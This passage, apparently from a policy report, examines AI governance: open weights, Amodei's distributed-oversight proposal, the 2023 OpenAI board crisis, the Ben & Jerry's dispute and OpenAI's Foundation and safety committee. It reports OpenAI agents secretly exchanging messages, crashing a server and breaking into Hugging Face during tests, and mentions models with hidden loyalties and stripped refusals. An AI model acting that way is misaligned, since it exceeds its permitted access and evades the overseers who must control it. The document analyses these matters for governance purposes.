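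Even with the same model, a company that runs 30,000 copies has far more power than someone who can afford to run only 30. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing, and that all four signed the letter. The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing for researchers and start-ups. That would narrow the gap, but it probably wouldn't give a university nearly as much computing power as a frontier company has.

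Open weights also help would-be rulers. People with enough skill can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so a government that wanted obedient AI officials would not have to persuade a developer to supply them. Hidden loyalties might be easier to find in a model that anyone can study, but most open-weight releases leave out the training data and much of the training code, where evidence of tampering might be.

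Ordinary misuse is another risk. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A critic quoted by The Next Web responded to the Hugging Face example by saying that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Both sides may be right about their own cases, since a technology company has security engineers that most hospitals lack.

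### Spreading oversight instead

On August 15, 2026, Amodei replied to the investor Gavin Baker in a post on X. He called it a "false choice" to say that AI must either be concentrated in a few hands through regulation or distributed widely. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation because of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing and data. Open weights help somewhat, he said, but they shift power to whoever has the most chips, largely the same frontier companies and perhaps their hardware suppliers.

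He proposes limiting the companies through fair institutions instead. He compares these institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. Courts spread power without giving everyone equal force, because even the strongest person in town has to obey a judge, and the judge has to follow rules that neither of them wrote.

Amodei also answered the charge that regulation would entrench Anthropic, saying the company favours rules that burden the leaders and spare smaller competitors, such as stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a threshold that he put at $500 million. In July he had written that Anthropic never sought a ban on open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

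White House adviser David Sacks dismissed the approach as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (2026), Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks also repeated the charge of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), and this is a better objection. Exemptions for small companies don't fully answer it, because an open-weight model good enough to compete with Claude would still face the strictest tests.

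The two camps disagree most sharply over a closed developer's power to cut off users. The developer can use it to stop someone planning an attack, but also to shut out a critic or a competitor. Publishing the weights takes that power away from everyone, including those who would have used it well. Distributed oversight, in which several independent bodies can each inspect, delay or stop a developer, leaves the power in place but gives outsiders a way to challenge its use.

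That remedy has its own dangers. The most capable AI stays with a few companies, so the public depends on the overseers' independence and skill. A company may hire them, mislead them or move faster than they can, and a government may use its authority over AI to gain control for itself. Officials can also lose interest. In his August post, Amodei welcomed reports that the Trump administration would test frontier models before release, but a month later Trump rejected the idea of new rules and called fears about AI's risks "a hoax", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

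Several overseers are safer than one only if they can find things out separately. Suppose each of three inspectors has a 30% chance of missing a secret loyalty in a model. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all rely on the same documents from the company, they could all miss it for the same reason, and the chance of that could be close to 30%.

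Amodei's post went on to describe the public's hostility to AI as "a crisis of trust" that advertising could not fix. He said that "actually curing cancer" would work (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). A cure would show that the technology can deliver what the companies promise, but it would also make the company that found it harder for a government to overrule.

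Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to spread both AI technology and its oversight, within limits. They want developers to adopt and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, let auditors search for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. This sharing can end one group's exclusive access without making model weights public. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model could not control all those systems.

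Most of these measures work only if they cover what a company does with its models before release, including models it never releases. The kind of pre-release testing Amodei supports would not have applied to Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily while the company had no plans to release it.

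## What happened when independent directors overruled a company?

An overseer with the power to stop a company may one day have to use it against the wishes of investors and staff. Independent directors tried to do so at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, and lost both times.

These directors were mission guardians, meaning that investors did not choose them and they were allowed to put the company's stated mission above investors' profit. Legal scholars disagree about what went wrong. Some think guardians are too weak to resist people with money at stake, while others object to giving so much power to people who answer to nobody.

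### Five days at OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit that needed more money than donors would give. To let Microsoft invest $1 billion, it moved its business and staff into a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's directors continued to control. These directors chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. Investors also accepted a profit cap of up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI told them that its mission came before profit and to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

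*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School (2026), reports that by late 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board. Three of the six board members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Together, Sutskever and the independent directors had four of the six votes.

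At noon on November 17, 2023, they told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

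Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. It publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever later testified that this was Toner.

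In messages published by The Verge (2026), Murati had already told Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", meaning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. On November 19 the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. He soon threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at the company and assured OpenAI's employees of jobs there too.

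The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

By November 22 the board had given in. Altman came back as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. The old directors still gained something, because Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after an outside review of his dismissal.

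### What the review and the witnesses added

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. According to the summary, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that they had the legal discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had hurried, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems.

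Outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence, and the committee that commissioned the review belonged to the board that had brought Altman back. But Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

Sutskever's own testimony supports the criticism of haste. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his answers to Musk's lawyers, who questioned him under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but he waited until several directors had left the board and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. When the independent directors then asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and sent it in a form that would disappear. He did not send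 it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people in them because, he said, it had not occurred to him. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

At the trial in May 2026, the jury watched recorded testimony from McCauley. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed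 'chaos'* (2026). She had nevertheless signed the letter demanding his return. Lopatto (2026) reports that Altman told the court he had called the dismissal "a terrible way to execute" such a decision.

One disputed episode shows how hard it is to separate honesty from safety. Musk's lawyers said Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert witness, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, admitted he did not know whether the internal safety board had reviewed the model.

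WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it sounds, because directors who can't rely on a chief executive's reports can't judge whether a release is safe. McCauley said the directors doubted that they were exercising meaningful oversight when the stakes for AI safety were about to get "a lot higher". Safety may have mattered to them even if no particular product prompted the dismissal. The court did not have to decide whether they were right, and Musk lost the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

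### Why the legal power was not enough

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over OpenAI but little real authority, partly because they lacked information. Fried and Reiter cite reporting that the board did not know about ChatGPT's release until after it happened. To get information without going through Altman, the directors relied heavily on evidence from one of his senior executives, but within days she was working to bring him back.

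Better information might have made the directors' case more convincing, but it would not have given them control of the people and computers that OpenAI needed. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with about 70 employees. Those who left could have continued much the same work at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. So even a director who didn't care about investors had a reason to give in.

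Toner's argument about the mission is strongest if closing OpenAI would have stopped or slowed dangerous work. Microsoft's job offers made that unlikely. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 he "definitely" did not think it would.

Sutskever recalled that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. A merger would have given OpenAI new managers, but the directors would still have had to persuade its staff to work for them.

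Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a sale of employees' shares to Thrive Capital in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of purchases of employees' shares and considering whether to value the shares at zero.

This gave employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but it does not prove that they signed for the money. They may have admired him, feared the company would collapse, or resented a decision the board had barely explained. Sutskever testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity.

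### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

The other case began in 2000, when the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. To complete the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board. Unilever became the only shareholder, appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The board protected the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block any use of the trademark that a majority reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Nine of its eleven seats belonged to independent directors, who elected one another, and only a majority of them could have one removed.

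For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In a later lawsuit, the board said that in 2008 Unilever had dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected that closing it would devastate the local economy. If that is accurate, independent directors can change an owner's decision when the cost to the owner is modest.

The dispute became public on July 19, 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, when the licence expired at the end of 2022. The board objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. Zinger could not exclude that territory, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that the brand would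 stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to that promise, and told NBC so.

At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Lawsuits followed in Israel and the United States, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott. Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

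The licence decision probably caused only part of that loss. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever published disappointing financial results at about the same time, and the loss was roughly 6% of its earlier market value of about $150 billion. The chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but critics had also attacked the company's wider performance. The state sales and the lawsuits are clearer evidence of the damage, because they were direct responses to the boycott.

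In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit. His licence had been about to expire, but the settlement gave him ownership of the business and permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' decision to end these sales had led Unilever to make them permanent.

The directors did win some concessions, but these did not achieve their main aim. After they sued, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative and to pay $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, though the two sides were soon back in court over how to carry out the agreement. Zinger did not receive the English trademarks, so the directors could claim to have partly separated their brand from his sales.

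Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors' terms to nine years, which removed board chair Anuradha Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. The 2000 agreement had protected them from dismissal by the owner, but that protection would be weak if the owner could lawfully rewrite the conditions for serving.

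### Do guardians do too little or too much?

The economists Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" to describe how investor pressure wears down a company's social commitments. They imagine a bidder who offers to buy a listed company and make it more profitable by doing something harmful. Suppose a shareholder would give up $10,000 to prevent the harm, but her few shares have only a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing to sell is then worth ten cents to her, so she will sell for even a small profit. If enough shareholders reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though most of them dislike the result. Managers who want to stay in control therefore drop the company's social commitments before a bidder appears.

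OpenAI had no scattered public shareholders, and a bidder could not buy out its nonprofit board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the theory by tracing the pressure to "superstakeholders", Microsoft and OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary investors, but then gave both groups a share of future profits. Fear of losing their jobs did little to make the staff cautious, because skilled AI developers could easily find another employer.

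On this account, guardians do too little because the people they need to restrain can ruin the company by leaving. The chapter proposes giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over several years, and fewer if it does not. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that the directors who measure it may themselves have drifted, and that some harms appear long after the shares have been paid out. A company could instead pay staff in cash, raised by selling bonds that convert into shares if the founders abandon the mission, but few investors may want such bonds.

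The chapter presents its explanation of November 2023 as speculation. The letter and Microsoft's offer fit that explanation well, but they are also consistent with the staff simply being loyal to Altman.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much. Investors can tie a manager's pay to profit, but nobody can write a reliable bonus scheme for benefiting humanity, so guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. Nobody can replace them if they pursue it badly, either. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", who can cause "double trouble" by harming investors and also defeating their own aim.

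Fried and Reiter think the directors' actions worked against their own aims at both companies. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop certain sales but ended up making them permanent. OpenAI's directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, in Fried and Reiter's view, but Altman ended up still in charge and most of the directors left the board. Researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever, later left to start competing companies.

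The two theories lead to opposite remedies. If guardians are too weak, a company should give less influence to people who profit from taking risks, but if guardians are too free, investors need a way to remove them. Fried and Reiter favour something like Anthropic's stockholder failsafe, which lets a large majority of stockholders change or end the guardians' powers. They concede that such a failsafe leaves guardians less able to protect the public.

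Both theories can be true of the same board. The directors of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had enough power to start a damaging fight but not enough to win it. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce the end of a licence, but they could not stop Unilever from giving the licensee something better. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive but could not keep the staff. If the directors had been able to carry out their decisions, investors might still have suffered, but Ben & Jerry's would have left Israel and Altman would have left OpenAI.

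A failsafe might discourage guardians from starting such a fight, but it would not help them win an important one. For that, they would need powers they could enforce without the cooperation of the people they were overruling. Directors with such powers could also do more damage if they were wrong, which is why Fried and Reiter want someone to be able to remove them.

Neither theory supports relying on guardians alone. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that citizens who take AI's dangers seriously should not leave them to companies' private arrangements. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies achieve little if rivals without guardians take up the projects those companies abandon. Toner and McCauley had similarly argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

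### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Self-appointed guardians control some very successful companies. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey, and its trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses most of the shareholder-elected directors at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both companies have public investors, which may suggest that the arrangement can last.

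Fried and Reiter argue that these companies avoid the conflict because their guardians need profits. The Hershey Trust supports a school with income from the company, so its trustees would breach their duty if they chose directors who sacrificed profit for other aims. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, and its directors must put stockholders first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four purposes, and a profitable company serves all of them. Three are to pay for medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific or humanitarian work, and the fourth is to give the company a stable basis for its business.

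OpenAI's mission to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity may require it to give up a profitable product. A Hershey trustee who wants more money for the school and an investor who wants a larger dividend can usually support the same decision. Their counterparts at OpenAI might disagree about whether to release a model at all.

The comparison shows that control by self-appointed people doesn't have to damage a business. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research finding that foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, do fairly well financially. Some of that research suggests that keeping the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers helps to preserve the mission. But these companies provide little evidence about what guardians do when the mission costs the company money, which is when an AI company needs them.

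Fried and Reiter also set aside Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, where mission-driven bodies control the business but have no outside investors to overrule. That leaves Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic as the only companies they know of with this sharp conflict built in.

### How much can two failures prove?

Two of the three arrangements failed, but three cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if only 30% of such arrangements failed, each independently of the others, a group of three would include at least two failures about 22% of the time. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its public break, OpenAI's 2019 structure lasted more than four, and Anthropic has had its trust since 2023, so there were two breakdowns in almost 30 years of combined operation. That record is worrying for a safeguard against catastrophe, but it does not suggest that most guardians will soon wreck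 their companies.

Fried and Reiter present the cases as evidence of a risk, but they say that guardians may work well for a time or even indefinitely. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. That is a reason to check their account of motives and losses against other sources, though most of the events they describe are on public record.

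If OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, as WilmerHale found, it did what any board might do with a chief executive it thought dishonest. The dismissal would then be weaker evidence about people who sacrifice profit to a mission. The Ben & Jerry's case raises a similar doubt. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside the "historical social mission" that the 2000 agreement told directors to protect. If they are right, the directors exceeded their instructions, and a company might prevent a repeat by defining the mission more narrowly or by letting a neutral arbitrator interpret it.

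Fried and Reiter reply that the damage occurred regardless of motive, and that directors answerable to people with money at risk would probably have avoided it. That is plausible for Ben & Jerry's, since Unilever's appointees would have been unlikely to start the boycott. At OpenAI, a director chosen by Microsoft would at least have warned Microsoft. But that director might also have protected a chief executive who deserved to be fired, because replacing him threatened Microsoft's investment.

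It is also uncertain whether OpenAI's directors harmed investors or made the company less safe. They seriously endangered the investment, but the company's valuation was far higher three months later than it had been a year earlier. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on the risks of advanced AI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024. But some of the departures might have happened anyway. Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

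The OpenAI board lost in large part because it handled Altman's removal poorly. The directors could have checked Murati's evidence, heard Altman's answer, prepared a fuller explanation for staff and found a successor who supported the decision. Neither successor gave employees much reason to accept it, because Murati wanted it reversed and Shear demanded evidence.

But the structure contributed to some of these mistakes. The directors kept their plans secret because they feared Altman would stop them, which made it hard to question witnesses or consult Microsoft. They could act only after departures had changed the balance of the board, which encouraged them to move before it changed again. Even if they had dismissed him patiently and explained their reasons well, Microsoft could still have hired the staff. A fairer test of the design would need a board that had first investigated properly,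 found a willing successor and secured its computing supply, none of which OpenAI's board had done.

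## Who controls OpenAI?

After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI restructured its business but kept a nonprofit board in charge. The OpenAI Foundation now owns about a quarter of the business but appoints every director. It kept that power because OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that the charity stay in control.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

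OpenAI's original charter ruled out private gain and "irrevocably dedicated" its property to advancing safe AI research, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. The for-profit subsidiary created in 2019 had to honor that promise, so profits above the investors' cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also left the governance of AGI to the nonprofit and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so the nonprofit's directors could in principle have refused to sell AGI at all.

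By late 2024 these limits were making it harder to raise money. OpenAI wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*. That December OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a PBC with no profit cap. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap, according to Fried and Reiter.

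In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended nonprofit control. It completed the rest on October 28, 2025. The table below draws on a comparison of the three versions in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI policy groups who opposed the original plan. The comparison takes the nonprofit's two earlier stakes from press reports.

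| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the company | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
| Mission before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

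The nonprofit gave up its claim to any enormous profits in return for a much larger share of ordinary profits. It also lost its special authority over AGI, and Microsoft's rights now include AGI.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

Attorneys general are the main outsiders who can object if a charity's directors give away something valuable. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is incorporated there, and California's did because that office supervises charitable assets in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

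Critics petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Bonta that it was meeting its legal obligations and that many of the critics' arguments would fail if the facts were presented fairly. Bonta's office investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

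Neither state endorsed the result. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection". In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta's office promised not to object in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI. That promise holds only if OpenAI gave the state accurate information and left out nothing material.

### A quarter of the shares, all of the directors

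When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's control comes from a separate share class, Class N. As long as it owns one Class N share, it has a majority of the votes in any election of directors. It could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Its ordinary stake may already have shrunk. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and if it issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%.

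Other shareholders can challenge the Foundation only by removing directors. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the company, and two-thirds of that was just over 49%. Without Microsoft, they held only 47%. If each ordinary share carried equal votes, they could not use this power without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite".

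The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors, which would dilute the Class N share's power.

The Foundation's financial interest may still affect how it uses that power. It holds a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's stake at closing implied a valuation of about $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth over $5 trillion, assuming it issues no new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this potential payout could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public needs caution.

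### How the Foundation can stop a release

In most decisions, OpenAI's directors balance profit, mission and other people's interests, as in any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, however, the charter requires them to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee enforces that priority. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get.

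In August 2026, OpenAI thought its model Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging whether a model is safe to release, an internal Safety Advisory Group should first judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group advises Altman, who as chief executive decides whether to go ahead. The committee can then ask for more evidence, demand changes or stop the release.

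If Altman released the model anyway, the company would break its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could sue, or it could replace the company's directors, who could then dismiss him. Dismissal failed in 2023, but a delay should be easier to enforce because staff would keep their jobs and their chief executive, and so have less reason to leave for a rival.

When OpenAI designated Astra as critical in September, its framework still did not say what safeguards a critical model needs, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The company had planned to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had promised an update in August and paused many training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements. But without a written standard, the committee would have to judge safeguards that the company was devising as it went along.

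Outsiders do not know exactly how far the committee's authority extends. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or the 2024 board resolution that sets out its powers. Nor has it explained whether "safety and security" covers, for instance, a military contract or a model that only staff use.

### How well the arrangement has worked

Kolter gave the best evidence so far in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This partly meets Rosenbacke and colleagues' demand for a stop that someone has used. But he did not give enough detail for outsiders to tell how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. Those details matter because a company can accept a two-day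 wait for test results much more easily than a three-month delay while a competitor takes customers.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test because it happened before any release. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May 2026. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible for the break-in until Hugging Face disclosed it.

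The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it probably could have ordered the tests to stop. Either it knew about the warnings and allowed a dangerous test to continue, or the company failed to report them and the committee had no chance to use its power to halt the test. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

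The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff. The Foundation may be partly at fault, because the memorandum requires the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If the Foundation sees itself this way, it may not ask for staff to inspect the company's work.

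### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and it does help the Foundation's directors learn what the company is doing. But it also means that most of them may have to check, and if necessary overrule, plans they approved as company directors.

Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who became directors in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most company directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide which relationships would compromise a director's judgement.

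The second director who serves only on the Foundation's board is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and also sits on the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He is unlikely to underestimate the danger when deciding whether to approve a release. But he also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders can see little of his own work on the committee.

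### The critics' report card and OpenAI's reply

In October 2026, a year after the agreement, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Christiano had been appointed about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. The critics also listed financial conflicts, including a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares.

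The verdict on the board is fair, since two separate directors out of eleven satisfy the memorandum but cannot outvote the rest. The section on safety is less careful. It says OpenAI has dismantled safety teams since the restructuring, but the four teams it lists closed over roughly two years, and two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before the restructuring.

The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. In February, Fortune (2026) traced how the wording had changed in OpenAI's filings and quoted a critic who feared that the boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety. But the memorandum left the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and the company's charter now contains an explicit rule about safety. Whether anyone enforces that rule matters more than the loss of the word "safely".

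OpenAI points to what it has done since the break-in. It said in an August newsletter that it had taken a two-week pause and slowed the expansion of some of its most advanced training runs. It later said that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

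These steps are better evidence of caution than a mission statement, because a pause costs money. They are weaker evidence of who controls the company. Management could end a pause that it chose itself, so only a pause that the committee imposed would show the Foundation using its power.

### Does the PBC form protect profit?

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) for ordinary companies that wanted to add a public purpose. The PBC rules protect directors who give up some profit for that purpose. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026; abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI did the reverse, adding profit to an existing mission, so the same rules now protect directors who move away from the mission.

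Goldblatt also objects that the charter exempts directors from paying damages for careless decisions, including the ones that a company with a mission most needs to police. Another objection is that a goal as broad as benefiting humanity gives a court no definite standard for judging a decision.

Suppose OpenAI's directors must decide whether to delay a risky model for three months and lose $5 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but the safety clause in OpenAI's charter bars its directors from considering investors' losses at all. If the minutes showed that they released the model to protect the share price, they would have broken the charter.

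But the directors could defend the same choice by arguing that the mission requires a release, because OpenAI needs money to build AGI and a weaker OpenAI would leave the field to less careful companies. They might even be sincere. A court would find it hard to distinguish this argument from a concern for profit, because the charter does not specify how much danger is acceptable in pursuing the mission. The clause therefore works best against directors who admit to putting money first, and few directors would admit that.

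Outside safety and security, Goldblatt's argument is stronger. Directors have wide discretion to put profit ahead of the mission when they set prices, lobby against a law or choose customers. Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may use the same discretion to sacrifice too much profit. Both complaints are justified, because the law does not require directors to favor either profit or the mission in these decisions.

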